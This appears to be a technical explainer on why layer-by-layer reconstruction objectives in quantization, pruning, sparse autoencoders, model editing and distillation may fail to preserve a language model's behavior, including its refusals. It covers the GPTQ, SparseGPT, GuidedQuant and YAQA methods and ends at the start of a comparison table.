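# When matching a neural network's layers fails to preserve its behavior

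## What a local objective measures and what it leaves out

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Engineers often change parts of a network after training. They round its weights so that it fits on cheaper hardware, set some weights to zero, rewrite a single stored fact, or replace a layer with one that a person can interpret. Retraining the whole network after each change would take a lot of computation, so they usually work on one part at a time, fitting the changed part until its output nearly matches the original's on some sample text. This is a local reconstruction objective. It compares activations, the vectors that a network computes at a given layer for a given input.

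People usually want the changed network as a whole to preserve some behavior, such as predicting text as well as before or refusing harmful requests. A close match at each layer makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### How activations pass through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. After that, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, comes a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, while MLP layers process each position separately. Both kinds take their input from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their result back to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022),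 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector at one position after layer l as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is the attention layer's output and m(l) the MLP's. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary (a logit), and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting what is there, so an error in one layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Later layers also take their inputs from the stream, so the error changes their outputs even though their weights are unchanged. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, an error in the fifth layer passes through 91 more before it reaches the prediction.

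### The common form

Write f for the original part of the network and g for the changed part. Let x₁ to x_N be the inputs that reach this part when the network runs on a small sample of text, the calibration data. The local objective is then to choose, among all permitted g, the one that minimizes

(1/N) Σₙ ||f(xₙ) − g(xₙ)||².

The double bars with the square denote the sum of the squared components of the difference between the two output vectors. The average of this quantity is the reconstruction error. Only permitted choices of g are considered because, without a restriction, the best choice would be g = f, which has zero error but gains nothing. The changed part must be smaller or sparser than the original, or differ from it in one chosen respect, and the best candidate is the one that meets this requirement with the lowest reconstruction error.

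Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, gives the plainest example of a local objective. For a layer with weights W and calibration inputs X, *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) looks for a matrix Ŵ, with entries on a fixed grid of values, that minimizes ||WX − ŴX||², working column by column. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) adapts this to pruning by replacing the grid with a mask that sets a chosen share of the weights to zero. Frantar and Alistarh call the method "entirely local" because it uses no gradient information from the network as a whole.

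In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the target is the activation itself, so f(x) is x. The SAE has to rebuild x as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, drawn from a large dictionary. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses the standard measure of reconstruction error, the mean over tokens of ||x − x̂||², where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. A transcoder is similar, but its f is a real layer, so it reproduces the layer's output from the layer's input.

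Model editing fits the form less neatly. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, treats one MLP matrix as a table that returns a stored value for each key. It keeps the matrix's outputs on ordinary keys as close as possible to the old ones while making one particular key (the Space Needle, say) return a new value (Paris). It represents the ordinary keys with statistics from a sample of Wikipedia text. This objective is local, but ROME finds the new value by running the full network and searching for a vector that makes the desired answer likely. AlphaEdit, a later method that Suresh and Hariharan (2026) re-ran in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, adds a stricter condition by allowing only weight changes that leave the matrix's output unchanged, up to numerical precision, for a sample of facts to be preserved.

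Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Most versions compare only the two models' outputs. *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014) added a comparison of hidden layers, in which the student's middle layer has to predict the teacher's. The student was narrower than the teacher, so the two vectors had different lengths, and the researchers trained an extra map from one to the other. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026) also had to handle a difference in scale. The mean squared size of the teacher's mid-network activations was about 300,000, compared with about 100,000 in a small pretrained model of the kind used as a student, so the researchers rescaled both before comparing them. Whether two activations count as the same therefore depends partly on how researchers choose to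 map and scale them.

| Setting | Part replaced | What the new part must match | Constraint on the new part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | A layer's weights | The layer's output on calibration text | Weights lie on a coarse fixed grid |
| Pruning | A layer's weights | The layer's output on calibration text | A set share of weights is zero |
| Sparse autoencoder | The activation at one layer | That activation | Few features active at once |
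| Model editing (ROME) | One MLP weight matrix | Its old output on ordinary keys | One chosen key returns a new value |
| Hidden-layer distillation | The whole teacher | The teacher's middle-layer activations | The student is much smaller |

One could apply the same formula to the complete network, with f as the whole original model. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) starts from that version but notes that it takes as much memory as the full model, which is why people usually cut the network into pieces and fit them in turn. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, still describes layer-wise quantization this way, and points out that although each layer is fitted separately, the errors of early layers reach later ones through their inputs.

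### Three things one may want to preserve

The easiest thing to measure is how well the network predicts ordinary text. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of 3.139 for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. This is a perplexity of about 23, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 23 equally likely tokens. Replacing the activations at layer 6 with a standard SAE's reconstruction of them raised the loss by 0.145 and the perplexity to nearly 27.

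Both numbers compare a model with the text. To compare the changed model with the original one, researchers use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If the original gives probabilities p(x) to the possible next tokens and the changed model gives q(x), then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The difference matters more than it may seem. Suppose that at two places in a text the original model gives the correct next word probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the changed model gives 0.2 and 0.8. The perplexity over the two places is 2.5 for both models. If there are only two candidate words at each place, though, the KL divergence is 0.83 at both. The changed model has reversed every prediction and its perplexity hasn't moved.

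Behavior on a particular kind of prompt, such as a request for help with a crime, may also matter. The usual measure here is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, which can change independently of the quality of ordinary answers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested a 4-bit GPTQ version of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Compared with the unquantized model, its BERTScore, which measures how closely generated text resembles a reference, rose by 8.5 percentage points, while its refusal rate fell by 68 points.

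The third candidate is the computation behind the output. Interpretability researchers have the most reason to want it, since they put stand-ins into a network to learn how the original works. Matching the output doesn't guarantee matching the computation. Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs to reproduce activations and others "end to end", to reproduce the network's final predictions. They then compared one SAE of each type, chosen so that both raised the loss by almost the same amount (0.145 and 0.144). With the end-to-end SAE, activations at every later layer matched the originals much less closely. The network was making similar predictions, possibly through a different computation.

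Elhage and colleagues' account of the residual stream gives an extreme case of this. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, leaves the model's behavior exactly the same, even though the activations can differ greatly from the originals. So a close activation match isn't necessary for the same behavior. An exact match at some layer, for every token and every input, would be sufficient if everything after that layer stayed the same, but compression never achieves one. The practical question is how an error of a given small size affects the model's behavior.

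### Two errors of the same size

For a linear layer, the average in the local objective has a simple exact form. *Product-Aware Deterministic Rounding for Quantized Matrix Multiplication* (2026) writes it as

Σⱼ eⱼᵀ M eⱼ, with M = XᵀX / N.

Here eⱼ is the error in the weights that feed the layer's j-th output, and X holds the N calibration inputs, one per row. The matrix M records how strongly the calibration text drives each input direction, so a weight error adds a lot to the objective where the calibration inputs are large and almost nothing where they are close to zero. But the sum over j counts every output equally, regardless of what later layers do with it.

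A two-number example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model's activation at some layer is (h₁, h₂), and the rest of the network computes a refuse-minus-comply score from it:

score = 10·h₁ + 0.1·h₂.

The model refuses if the score is positive and complies if it is negative. For one harmful request, the activation is (0.04, 1), so the score is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and the model refuses. One replacement for the layer makes an error of (−0.1, 0), and another makes an error of (0, −0.1).

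The squared size of both errors is 0.01, so the local objective rates the replacements as equally good. With the error in h₁ the score falls to −0.5, and the model complies. With the error in h₂ it falls to 0.49, and nothing visible happens. A comparison of outputs would separate the two at once. If refusing and complying are the only options and softmax turns the score into a probability, the chance of refusal drops from 62 to 38 percent in the bad case, a KL divergence of 0.12. In the harmless case the divergence is about 0.000012, some ten thousand times smaller. (In a real network the gradient of the output with respect to the activation plays the part of the 10 and the 0.1.)

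The problem is worse if the replacement can keep only one of the two numbers, which is a crude picture of what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does. Dropping h₁ gives a squared error of 0.0016, 625 times smaller than the error of 1 from dropping h₂, so minimizing the local objective means dropping h₁. But dropping h₁ lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, while dropping h₂ would lower it only to 0.4. Braun and colleagues raise this objection to standard SAE training, arguing that a feature's effect on squared error may not reflect how much the feature matters to the network's performance.

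The weights 10 and 0.1 are invented, so they can't show how often real networks are this lopsided. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) gets somewhat closer to an answer. It first proves the general point with pairs of two-dimensional reconstructions that have equal squared error and sparsity. In each pair, one reconstruction does more damage to what a linear readout can recover about the first coordinate, and the other does more damage to the second. The paper then reports results for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with an added term that protects such readouts. Damage to the readouts fell by about 11 percent, while reconstruction error stayed within a third of a percent of its former value. So in a real model, too, the error can be redistributed with almost no change in its size. But these readouts are fitted afresh to each reconstruction, whereas the later layers of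 a network stay fixed, so the result shows which information survives but not whether the network uses it.

### Rare inputs in an average

The other omission comes from the 1/N, which averages rare, large errors with many small ones. Suppose a changed layer has a squared error of 0.01 on nearly every prompt, but 1.0 on one prompt in a thousand. That rare error is a hundred times the size of the one that flipped the decision above, yet it raises the average only from 0.010 to 0.011. An engineer who looks only at the average would probably take the difference for noise.

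A local objective includes the error on rare prompts only if the calibration data contains such prompts. Frantar and colleagues calibrate GPTQ on 128 random segments of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of crawled web pages. They chose generic text so that calibration would use nothing specific to the test tasks. If one segment in a thousand were of the rare kind that matters, a random sample of 128 would contain none about 88 percent of the time, and the error on those inputs would then add nothing to the objective.

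Comparing final predictions corrects the equal weighting of directions, but rare prompts still count for little because the KL divergence is also averaged over a body of text. If the flipped refusal, with its divergence of 0.12, occurred on one prompt in a thousand, it would add about 0.00012 to that average. To give rare prompts more weight, someone has to decide beforehand which ones matter and add them to the data or test them separately.

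### Where the three views part

Engineers who match each layer argue that if every layer stays close enough to the original, the network's behavior will in practice stay close too, and that this approach takes far less computation than any alternative. Those who match the network's output argue that errors should be weighted by their effect on the final predictions, because equal errors in a layer can have very unequal effects. Those who test safety behavior directly argue that neither kind of average error can show whether a behavior like refusal has been preserved, so it must be measured on the finished network.

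Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether small errors grow, cancel or get absorbed as they pass through the later layers. Intuition is a poor guide here. Guo shows that even in a network of two linear layers with a single weight each, correcting the second layer for the first one's error can leave the output further off than no correction would. Researchers also disagree about whether the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct is noise or something the network needs, whether an edit to one layer changes only the intended fact, and whether a student that matches its teacher's activations or predictions also takes on its behavior. Anyone about to release a changed model most needs to know which tests on the complete network would catch a failure that layer-by-layer measurements don't reveal.

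## The case for matching each layer

If every changed layer matched the original exactly on every input, the network would keep all its behavior, including its refusals, its grammar and anything nobody had thought to test. Engineers who use local objectives assume that close matches will preserve nearly all of that behavior.

Matching each layer separately also takes less memory. A model with 175 billion parameters takes up 326 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, several times what a single graphics processor (GPU) can hold. Frantar and colleagues still run GPTQ on a model of this size with one 80-gigabyte GPU, because they load only one transformer block at a time. This takes about four hours.

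Part of each layer's problem is also easy to solve. Once someone has decided which weights a pruned layer keeps, finding their best values is a linear regression, which has an exact solution. The kept weights are the coefficients that best predict the layer's old output from the remaining inputs. Frantar and Alistarh point out that choosing the best set of weights and their values together is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Choosing the best grid value for every weight in quantization is also NP-hard. In practice, the methods make these choices greedily and use exact formulas for everything else.

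### From the network's loss to the layer's error

The formulas behind GPTQ come from work on whole networks. In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to know how much a network's training error E would rise if they deleted a given weight. Trying every deletion would have taken too long, so they approximated E near the trained weights with a Taylor series:

ΔE ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

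Here δ is the vector of changes to the weights, g is the gradient of E, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of weights interact. They assumed that training had converged, which makes g zero, and they ignored interactions between weights by keeping only the diagonal of H. Under these assumptions, deleting a weight w_q increases E by ½H_qq·w_q². In a digit-recognition network with about 2,600 adjustable parameters, the predicted increases in E stayed accurate until roughly 800 parameters had been deleted.

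Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole matrix. They found large off-diagonal entries in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses these entries to adjust the remaining weights after each deletion. In a nine-weight network that computes exclusive-or, Optimal Brain Damage deleted a weight whose loss retraining could not fix. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight, adjusted the rest and reached zero error without retraining.

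The obstacle is the size of H. A single 768-by-768 matrix, small by current standards, has 589,824 weights, so its Hessian has about 350 billion entries. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Dong, Chen and Pan, 2017) avoided this problem by replacing the network's error with the error in one layer's output. *Optimal Brain Compression* (Frantar, Singh and Alistarh, 2022) then showed how to apply the Surgeon formulas to this layer error without further approximation, for rounding as well as deletion. In a linear layer, the weights that feed one output don't affect the others, and all outputs share the same Hessian, 2M, where M is the 768-by-768 matrix of input second moments from the previous section. The Taylor series is also exact, because the layer's squared error is quadratic and starts at its minimum of zero.

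This exactness comes from changing the target, which discards information about the rest of the network. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) starts from the network's loss and assumes that the gradient is negligible and that H is block-diagonal, meaning that an error in one layer doesn't alter the effect of an error in another. The new target also ignores how much later layers amplify a weight's effect. Hassibi and Stork's H includes this because they compute it from the gradients of the network's final output, whereas M depends only on the layer's inputs.

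For some networks this loss seems to matter little. In *Up or Down?*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) simplified the network's loss function to a layer-wise one to decide whether to round each weight up or down. With 4-bit weights and no fine-tuning, two standard image classifiers, ResNet18 and ResNet50, stayed within 1 percent of their original accuracy.

### How other weights compensate for a change

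Changing the weights for one output of a linear layer by δ produces an average squared error of δᵀMδ in that output. Suppose weight q must change by a fixed amount c, which is −w_q if the weight is deleted and the chosen grid value minus w_q if it is rounded. The other weights can change freely, so the task is to minimize δᵀMδ subject to δ_q = c.

Setting the derivative of δᵀMδ − 2λ(δ_q − c) to zero gives Mδ = λe_q, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier and e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. Hence δ = λM⁻¹e_q. For δ_q to equal c, λ must be c / [M⁻¹]_qq, and so

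δ = c · M⁻¹e_q / [M⁻¹]_qq, at a cost of c² / [M⁻¹]_qq.

Now suppose the layer has two weights, (0.4, 0.4), and two inputs, each with a second moment of 1, whose correlation is 0.9. Deleting the first weight and leaving the second unchanged gives a mean squared output error of 0.4² = 0.16. But the second input usually rises and falls with the first, so a larger second weight can make up for most of the deleted one. The formula raises the second weight by 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, to 0.76. This reduces the error to 0.16 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.0304, less than a fifth of the uncompensated error, with the same number of zeros in the layer.

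The gain depends entirely on the correlation. If the inputs have a correlation of −0.9 on some new kind of text, the larger second weight pushes the output the wrong way. The error is then

0.4² + 0.36² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.36 ≈ 0.549,

compared with 0.16 for the layer that nobody compensated. A reversal this complete is an extreme case, but compensation can hurt well before that. In this example it does so whenever the correlation on new text is below 0.45, half its calibration value.

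Rounding works the same way. If the weights must be multiples of 0.25, rounding each to its nearest permitted value gives (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.038. If we instead round the first weight to 0.5 and adjust the second to compensate, the second becomes 0.31, which rounds to 0.25. The error of (0.5, 0.25) is 0.0055, about a seventh as large, even though 0.25 is further than 0.5 from the second weight's original value of 0.4.

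### GPTQ and SparseGPT

GPTQ applies this rule to every weight in a layer, one column at a time. Its predecessor, the quantizer in *Optimal Brain Compression*, always chose the remaining weight whose rounding would add the least error, so each row of the matrix had its own order and its own sequence of inverse matrices. Frantar and colleagues found that in large layers a fixed order does almost as well. All rows can then share one sequence of inverses, which cuts the running time by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Two further changes make the method usable on very large models. GPTQ works through 128 columns before updating the rest of the matrix, because with constant small updates a GPU spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. It also computes the necessary parts of the inverse in advance with a Cholesky decomposition, a stable way of factoring a matrix. Updating the inverse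 repeatedly had accumulated numerical errors that ruined at least a few layers in nearly every model above a few billion parameters.

After quantizing a block, GPTQ runs the calibration text through it and uses the output as the input for the next block. Each layer is therefore fitted to the inputs it will receive in the quantized network. Its target, though, is what the original weights would produce from those inputs, which may differ from the activations in the original network. Frantar and colleagues report that using the quantized blocks' outputs noticeably improves results with almost no extra computation.

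SparseGPT follows the same column order. For each group of 128 columns, it deletes the weights whose removal adds the least error after compensation and adjusts the columns to the right. Full regression would adjust every surviving weight in a row, but each row loses different weights, so each would need its own matrix inversion. SparseGPT gives up some of the possible compensation so that the rows can share their inverses.

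The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia text, for three sizes of OPT, an open family of language models. (The unchanged models' figures differ by up to 0.01 between the two papers.)

| Change to the model | 125 million parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.65 | 10.13 | 8.34 |
| 4 bits, nearest value | 37.28 | 11.32 | 10.54 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 31.12 | 10.31 | 8.37 |
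| Half the weights deleted, smallest first | 193 | 12,000 | 43,000 |
| Half the weights deleted, SparseGPT | 36.85 | 11.17 | 8.21 |

Both 4-bit methods use the same grid, so compensation accounts for the whole difference between them. In the largest model, it removes nearly all the damage. The smallest model does much worse, and SparseGPT raises its perplexity by a third. Frantar and Alistarh suspect that large models are easier to prune because they have more parameters than they need. If so, the results reflect the model's spare capacity as well as the quality of the local match. Perplexity also doesn't measure refusals, which fell sharply in the small GPTQ model that Kadadekar tested.

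Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024) measured how much regression helps pruning in *Reconstruct the Pruned Model without Any Retraining*. They removed half the parameters of BERT, an older language model, in whole groups, and then used least squares to make the remaining groups compensate for the missing ones. This reconstruction raised the average score on eight language tasks from 57.0 to 78.4 with one rule for choosing what to remove, and from 80.5 to 85.7 with a better rule. The original model scored 87.5. Local fitting therefore recovered most of the loss in both cases, although switching to the better rule without any fitting improved the score slightly more than adding fitting to the first rule.

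### Bounds on the accumulated error

The case for local objectives needs some assurance that small errors in the layers add up to a small error at the end. Dong and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for fully connected networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. If ε_k is the root-mean-square error that pruning causes in layer k when the layer receives its original inputs, and Ŵ_k is the layer's pruned weight matrix, the error at the output of an L-layer network is at most

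ε_L + Σ_{k<L} ε_k · ‖Ŵ_{k+1}‖ · … · ‖Ŵ_L‖.

Here ‖Ŵ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Each layer adds its own error to the error from the layer before. A matrix can multiply the length of that earlier error by at most its norm, and a ReLU never increases the difference between two vectors. Therefore, as the layer errors shrink to zero, the output error must too.

The bound is usually far too loose to be useful as a numerical guarantee. A matrix that rotates 768-dimensional vectors leaves the length of every error unchanged, yet its norm is about 28. After ten such layers, the bound would allow an error to grow more than 200 trillion times. Dong and colleagues reply that the output itself grows by about the same factor, so the relative error stays manageable. That is plausible if a network amplifies errors and ordinary activations alike, but the theorem doesn't establish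 that it does, and its proof doesn't cover the attention layers or residual stream of a transformer. Error growth in transformers therefore has to be measured, and it seems to depend on an error's size and location. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that small errors grew with depth, while later layers partly absorbed larger errors that began in the middle or late layers.

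### The linearity theorem

A more useful result would predict how much worse the model gets. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, offer a formula for the rise in perplexity (PPL). For each weight matrix W_l, they define a relative error

t_l² = ‖Ŵ_l − W_l‖² / ‖W_l‖²,

averaged over any randomness in the rounding. This is an error in the weights, whereas GPTQ minimizes an error in the layer's output. If every t_l is small enough, the theorem gives the expected perplexity as

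PPL(Ŵ) ≈ PPL(W) + Σ_l α_l t_l².

Each layer has its own coefficient α_l, which doesn't depend on the compression method. The same relative error does ten times as much damage in a layer whose coefficient is ten times as large.

The theorem assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of perplexity, although this is unnecessary if rounding errors average to zero. Perplexity must also be three times continuously differentiable near those weights. The most demanding assumption is that the Hessian, after rescaling by the size of each layer's weights, is roughly diagonal, with the same value for every weight in a layer. Errors in different layers then don't interact, every direction within a layer matters equally, and the Taylor series from Optimal Brain Damage reduces to the sum above.

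The direct evidence for this last assumption is limited to plots for small samples of parameters from the smallest OPT model, and Hassibi and Stork had found the opposite pattern in their much smaller networks. However, a weaker condition may be enough. If the errors point in random directions, the interactions average out and only the mean of the diagonal matters. HIGGS, the quantization method that Malinovskii and colleagues built on the theorem, applies a random rotation to the weights before rounding them, which should make the directions of the errors closer to random.

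For the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions closely matched measured perplexity above about 3 bits per weight but diverged from it below that. To estimate each α_l, the researchers added random noise to one layer at a time, at 15 strengths, and measured the perplexity of the whole network. They then used the coefficients to decide how many bits each layer should get. At an average of 3.25 bits, perplexity was 6.36, compared with 7.13 for GPTQ and 5.61 for the original model. So they fitted each layer locally, but used whole-network measurements to decide which layers should get more precision.

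Malinovskii and colleagues say that the theorem has "no direct bearing" on objectives like GPTQ's, and the two-weight example shows why. Deleting the first weight without compensation changes the weights by (−0.4, 0), a squared distance of 0.16. With compensation, the change is (−0.4, 0.36), a squared distance of 0.29. Compensation moves the weights further from the originals but brings the layer's output on the calibration text much closer to the original output. A formula based only on weight error would therefore rank the two versions of the layer in the wrong order. The theorem supports the general idea of adding up damage layer by layer, but it doesn't prove that GPTQ's objective is the right one.

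### Layer-wise quantization in 2026

Some of the best quantization results still come from local objectives. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far on the Llama and Qwen model families at every size from 1 to 4 bits per weight, using a method that fits one layer at a time without fine-tuning. The method keeps GPTQ's squared error and column-by-column compensation. Its main change is to give different columns different numbers of bits.

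This helps because a layer's inputs differ in how much of each one the earlier inputs can't predict. In the two-input example, that amount is 1 for the first input and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for the second. GPTQ uses the same grid spacing for both, and its error is proportional to the average of these numbers, 0.595. WaterSIC uses finer spacing for less predictable inputs and coarser spacing for the others, which makes its error proportional to their geometric mean, 0.436. For the same error, WaterSIC would need about 0.22 fewer bits per weight than a version of GPTQ that also compresses the rounded weights with a standard data-compression code. As the correlation approaches 1, the geometric mean goes to zero while the average stays above 0.5, so GPTQ can fall short of the best possible method by any amount.

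Lifar and colleagues prove that WaterSIC stays within 0.255 bits per weight of the theoretical limit, whatever the correlations between inputs. The proof treats the weights as independent draws from a normal distribution and applies when the rounding is fairly fine. WaterSIC also needed several adjustments to work on real models. *SoftWater* (2026) reuses its rounding procedure for the final matrix, which produces the logits. It mentions corrections for activation drift and for the residual stream but leaves them out because no layer follows that matrix.

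The limit in this proof applies to a single layer's squared error. If real weights behave roughly like the model in the proof, a better solver for the same objective could save at most about a quarter of a bit per weight. Larger improvements would have to come from other changes, such as fine-tuning the quantized network, which Lifar and colleagues also tried, or using an objective that accounts for how later layers affect the error.

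## The case for matching the network's output

People who favor output objectives accept large activation errors if the network's final predictions barely change. Braun and colleagues apply this reasoning to interpretability with end-to-end SAEs, although a different computation can produce similar predictions. In compression, most methods of this kind still work on one layer at a time, but they change how they weigh the layer's errors.

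### From an activation error to a change in predictions

Take one position in a text, where the original network gives the possible next tokens probabilities p. An error δ in some activation changes the logits. If Δ(x) is the change in the logit of token x, softmax turns the new logits into the probabilities

q(x) = p(x) e^Δ(x) / Σ_y p(y) e^Δ(y).

Putting this into the KL divergence gives an exact expression:

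KL(p ‖ q) = log Σₓ p(x) e^Δ(x) − Σₓ p(x) Δ(x).

For small Δ the first-order terms cancel, which leaves half the variance of Δ under the original probabilities. In matrix form this is ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution. (Raising every logit by the same amount has zero variance, and it does indeed leave the probabilities unchanged.)

To get back to the activation, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to it. A small error changes the logits by about Jδ, so

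KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ.

J depends on all the later layers, and F depends on the probabilities the network assigns to the tokens. Plain squared error, δᵀδ, replaces JᵀFJ with the identity matrix, apart from a constant factor, so it treats errors of the same size as equally harmful in every direction.

In the earlier refusal example, the score was 10·h₁ + 0.1·h₂ and the chance of refusal was 62 percent, so J is (10, 0.1). With only two options, F is a single number, 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.235. The formula predicts a divergence of 0.1175 for the error (−0.1, 0), close to the exact 0.1225, and 0.000012 for (0, −0.1). The error (−0.01, 1) has about a hundred times the squared size of either, but its two parts cancel in the score, so the chance of refusal doesn't change.

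With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, computing J at every position would take far too long. A faster method draws a token from the network's own predictions and computes the gradient g of that token's log-probability with respect to the activation. The average of (gᵀδ)² over these draws equals δᵀJᵀFJδ, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for every layer.

Unlike the Taylor series behind Optimal Brain Damage, this formula doesn't assume that training has converged. The divergence has its minimum value of zero when the network is unchanged, so its first-order term is zero for any network.

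### How well local error predicts damage

If the identity were a good substitute for JᵀFJ, larger errors would do more damage wherever they occurred. An attention layer, for example, has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens it attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them. In *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity*, Dewage, Pensky and De Silva (2026) tested something close to this prediction on nine language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They rounded one matrix at a time to 3 or 4 bits, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and measured the change in perplexity.

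Among 3-bit matrices of the same type, the relative error in the weights typically explained about 4 percent of the variation in damage. The type of matrix explained more than the error did in every model, and 34 percent in one of them. (The study also reports that a matrix's layer explained 15 to 36 percent. But sorting 128 measurements into 32 layers would explain about 24 percent by chance.)

This is weaker evidence against GPTQ's objective than it looks, because GPTQ doesn't minimize the error in the weights. In ten of the 36 combinations of model and matrix type, that error also hardly varied between layers, so it couldn't have explained much of the variation. Dewage and colleagues also tried a measure closer to GPTQ's objective, which weights each squared error by the average squared size of its input. It typically explained 20 percent of the variation for value matrices but less than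 5 percent for the other three types. This measure still omits the correlations between inputs that GPTQ uses, so the full objective might explain more.

### Larger blocks and gradient weights

One early remedy was to fit a larger piece of the network at once. BRECQ, a 2021 method for image networks, fitted each residual block as a unit so that the layers inside it could offset one another's errors. Kim, El Halabi and colleagues (2025) explain in *GuidedQuant* that BRECQ accounted for interactions between weights in the same block but ignored those between blocks. BRECQ also used a first-order approximation at the block's output to avoid handling the enormous Hessian of the block's weights.

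GuidedQuant itself goes back to single layers and multiplies each output's error by a gradient. If Zᵢⱼ is the layer's j-th output at token i, and gᵢⱼ is the gradient of the text-prediction loss with respect to it, the objective is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ( gᵢⱼ (Zᵢⱼ − Ẑᵢⱼ) )².

This puts more weight on outputs that affect the loss, but it can't represent cancellation between outputs, so it would penalize the harmless error (−0.01, 1).

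Using the objective exactly would require a separate matrix of input statistics for every output. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 110 terabytes of storage and 13,000 GPU-hours for Llama-2-7B. They instead divide each layer's outputs into at most four groups and average the squared gradients within each group. All outputs in a group then count equally, so the method loses most of its information about which outputs matter and mainly keeps a weight for each token.

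One set of token weights per layer seems to be enough. Kim and colleagues rounded Llama-2-7B to about 2 bits per weight, using the same solver and calibration text each time. Perplexity on WikiText-2 was 23.31 with unweighted errors, 9.00 with one set of token weights per layer and 8.83 with four, against 5.12 for the original model. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from giving tokens different weights. Weighting helped much less at higher precision, lowering perplexity from 5.89 to 5.57 at 3 bits and from 5.26 to 5.21 at 4 bits.

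The extra computing time and disk space for this model were modest. Computing the gradients took 0.3 hours on one A100 GPU. With four groups, computing the input statistics took half an hour longer on four smaller GPUs, and the statistics took up 106 gibibytes of disk space, compared with 27 for the unweighted version.

### Rounding to preserve the full model's output

In *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding*, Tseng, Sun and De Sa (2025) present YAQA ("Yet Another Quantization Algorithm"), which aims to minimize the KL divergence from the original model directly. They object that GuidedQuant computes its gradients using the actual next token in the text, while the formula for KL requires tokens drawn from the model's predictions. In the refusal example, the squared gradient with respect to the score is 0.14 if the text continues with a refusal and 0.39 if it doesn't. The correct value is 0.235,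 the average of the two weighted by the model's probabilities.

For an error E in a layer's weights, the second-order formula becomes ½ vec(E)ᵀH vec(E), where vec lists the entries of E as one long vector and H is the Hessian of the KL divergence. H is again too large to use directly. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, YAQA approximates it by a Kronecker product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, H_O for the outputs and H_I for the inputs, and minimizes

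tr(Eᵀ H_O E H_I).

If H_O is the identity and H_I is the matrix M of input second moments, this is GPTQ's objective. In the models Tseng and colleagues examined, H_O was far from the identity and approximately low-rank, so a small share of output directions accounted for most of the effect on predictions. The approximation assumes that the same output directions matter whichever inputs are active.

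YAQA estimates the two matrices by holding one fixed while it solves for the other. Its more accurate version uses gradients from whole sequences, since attention lets an activation at one token affect predictions at later ones. No layer mixes tokens after the final matrix, so a forward pass is enough to compute that matrix's Hessian exactly, as *SoftWater* shows.

When GPTQ rounds a weight, it compensates for the error by adjusting other weights that feed the same output, whereas YAQA can also adjust weights that feed other outputs. This roughly doubles the rounding time, but rounding takes little time compared with estimating the matrices.

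Tseng and colleagues compared the three objectives on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the same set of permitted values for each and no fine-tuning. They measured accuracy as the average over five question-answering and reasoning tasks, on which the original model scored 69.82 percent.

| Method | KL, 2 bits | KL, 3 bits | KL, 4 bits | Accuracy, 2 bits | Accuracy, 3 bits | Accuracy, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
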